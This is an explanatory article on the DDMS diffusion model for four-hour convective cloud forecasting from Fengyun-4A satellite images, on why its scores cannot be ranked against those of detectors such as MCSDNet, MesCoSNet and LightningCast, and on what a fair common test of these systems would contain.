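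The Deep Diffusion Model of Satellite Data (DDMS) forecasts how clouds will look over the next four hours, in 15-minute steps. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology says its researchers led the project. The China Meteorological Administration's *Satellite Data powers new breakthroughs in weather forecasting research* names a researcher from the administration's satellite centre first. An early version of the study appeared in 2024 as *Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite*, and *PNAS* published the study in 2025.

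An ordinary network trained to minimise the average squared error tends to produce blurred forecasts. Suppose a cloud top is equally likely to cool to 213 K or warm to 273 K. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 243 K. This is just too warm to meet Maddox's limit of 241 K, so a threshold method would find no storm in the forecast, even though the chance of one was 50%.

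A diffusion model can instead generate one realistic outcome at a time. In the standard method, training starts with a real image $x_0$ and adds random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ increases, so noise gradually replaces the image. The network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To make a forecast, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, using the recent satellite images as a guide. Different starting noise leads to different possible forecasts.

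DDMS has two branches, according to The Standard. One makes a conventional forecast with a single definite result, and the other represents the random part of the clouds' development. The input is two hours of infrared images from Fengyun-4A. After DDMS forecasts the future images, a separate network marks the convective clouds on them, according to Meteorological Technology International. Errors in the forecast images therefore carry over into the marking.

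The researchers trained DDMS on images from 2018 to 2021 and tested it on May to August of 2022 and 2023. The area covers about 20 million km², including China, Korea and Southeast Asia. The preprint's monthly CSI values range from about 0.29 to 0.40. If misses and false alarms were equally common, a CSI of 0.35 would mean the system found 52% of the convective cloud and that 48% of what it marked as convective cloud was not. These CSI values are far below MCSDNet's 0.872, but MCSDNet is given the image in which it detects storms, while DDMS has to predict the image.

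HKUST reports that DDMS was over 15% more accurate than existing systems at a scale of 48 km. For forecasts two to four hours ahead, the gain ranged from 3 to 16% and averaged 8.26%. HKUST does not specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, which makes a large difference when scores are low. A CSI of 0.35 after an 8.26% gain means that the older system scored 0.32 if the gain is relative, or 0.27 if it is in percentage points.

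When forecasts are scored at a scale of 48 km, one that places a storm 20 km from its true position often still counts as correct. This tolerance is reasonable for preparing emergency services across a province. But a young system 30 km across is smaller than one 48 km square, so a good score at this scale is weak evidence that DDMS can place such a system over the right district.

In October 2026, China's weather service released a severe-convection model for its Fengyun satellites that also uses two hours of images to forecast the next four hours. *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the study behind the model appeared in *PNAS* the year before, so the model is probably DDMS or closely based on it. According to *风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (高, 2026), the model separates the movement of large systems from the local growth and decay of small ones. This resembles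 the two branches of DDMS, although the announcement does not link them.

Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026) says that the model extends warning lead time to four hours, but the launch reports give no probability of detection or false alarm ratio at that range. Forecast accuracy normally falls as lead time increases. A weather service could use such a forecast to decide which regions to watch, then use a detector to find the storms that form there.

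Researchers have also applied the approach to images from the Meteosat satellite over the Indian Ocean. The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes in San Diego (CW3E) describes a diffusion model that uses six hours of infrared images to forecast the next six, also in 15-minute steps. The same satellite would provide suitable images for training a similar model for European Russia.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

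The table lists the systems with their targets and main results. POD is the probability of detection and FAR the false alarm ratio.

| System | Target | Input | Region | Time measured | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MesCoSNet | MCSs, marked with boxes | One Meteosat image | European Russia | None | POD 0.61, FAR 0.36, by system |
| MCSDNet | MCS pixels | Six Fengyun-4A images over 2.5 h | China | None | CSI 0.872, by pixel |
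| MCSeg | MCS outlines | Infrared images | 60°S–60°N | None | Close agreement with thresholds |
| Ti-UHRNet | Start of single storms | Two Fengyun-4A images 15 min apart, terrain | China, mainly plateau and mountains | 15–30 min before strong radar echo, two cases | CSI 0.879, by pixel |
| LightningCast | Lightning within 60 min | GOES images from one time | United States and nearby | Often 15–30 min before first flash | Notice time only |
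| DDMS | Convective cloud in the next 4 h | Two hours of Fengyun-4A images | East and Southeast Asia | Forecasts up to 4 h ahead | CSI about 0.29–0.40 |
| Fengyun severe-convection model | Severe convection in the next 4 h | Two hours of Fengyun-4 images | – | Forecasts up to 4 h ahead | None announced |

MesCoSNet's scores correspond to a CSI of 0.45, about half of MCSDNet's. Much of this gap could come from the difference between counting pixels and counting systems. For example, an image might show one mature system of 40,000 km² and five young ones of 707 km² each. At 16 km² per pixel, the mature system covers 2,500 pixels and the young ones 221 in total. A detector that finds the mature system perfectly but misses all five young ones has a probability of detection of 0.92 by pixel, but only 0.17 by system.

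The same alarm can also be correct for one system and false for another because the systems have different targets. If a small thunderstorm forms, produces lightning and dissipates within an hour, an alarm for it is a hit for LightningCast and probably for Ti-UHRNet, but a false alarm for a detector of MCSs. Networks that look for single storms have an easier task in this respect, because they do not have to predict which storms will grow and merge.

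The test images also differ. MCSDNet's cover a whole year, while those for DDMS come from the warm season. In MesCoSNet's images, about one pixel in 200 belonged to an MCS, while in Ti-UHRNet's about one in 12 belonged to its target. The slanted view of Russia alone could also make a network less accurate over Moscow than over southern China.

The times are also hard to compare, because 15 to 30 minutes is a delay for the MIPT and Obukhov Institute detector but advance notice for Ti-UHRNet and LightningCast.

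### What a fair common test would contain

A fair test would run all the detectors on the same images and score them against the same list of storms. Western Russia would suit a comparison with the Russian detectors, because researchers can check the results there against radar. The images should cover every day of several summers, including days without storms, and none of the networks should have trained on them. Developers would need to retrain the Chinese and American networks on earlier Meteosat images, because those networks were built for satellites with different channels and viewing angles. A second region, without dense radar coverage, could then show how well each detector works in a new place.

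Several experts should label the systems independently, without seeing any detector's output. For each system, the list should give the times of the first cold cloud, the first 35 dBZ echo, the first lightning and the cold cloud reaching 40,000 km². Anyone could then convert a delay measured from one of these points into a delay from another. The list should also include storms that never became MCSs, because those are the most likely false alarms.

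The organisers would release each image to the detectors only at the time it would have reached a forecaster, so that a network like MCSDNet could not use later images. The main result could be the share of systems each detector finds by the time they are 15, 30 and 60 minutes old, with every detector set to produce the same number of false alarms per day. To score position, the distance in kilometres between the detection and the true system would be fairer to small storms than the overlap of two boxes. The organisers should also test a simple temperature threshold, to show how much the networks improve on it.

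The test would need many storms. If a detector found 60% of 205 systems, the number of tracks in the Russian dataset, that percentage would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way from chance alone. Reducing the uncertainty to 3 points would require about 1,000 systems, and more if many of them formed on the same few days.

Forecasting systems such as DDMS and LightningCast would need a separate part of the test, with scores for each lead time and, for LightningCast, a check that lightning follows a 30% forecast about 30% of the time. China's weather service began a similar effort for forecasts in April 2026, when it launched a competition between AI forecasting models, with plans for a standardised evaluation covering all time scales (WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026)). If the evaluation includes the first few hours,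 it could provide a common score for systems like DDMS, but a test of how soon detectors find new MCSs would still need its own labelled start times.
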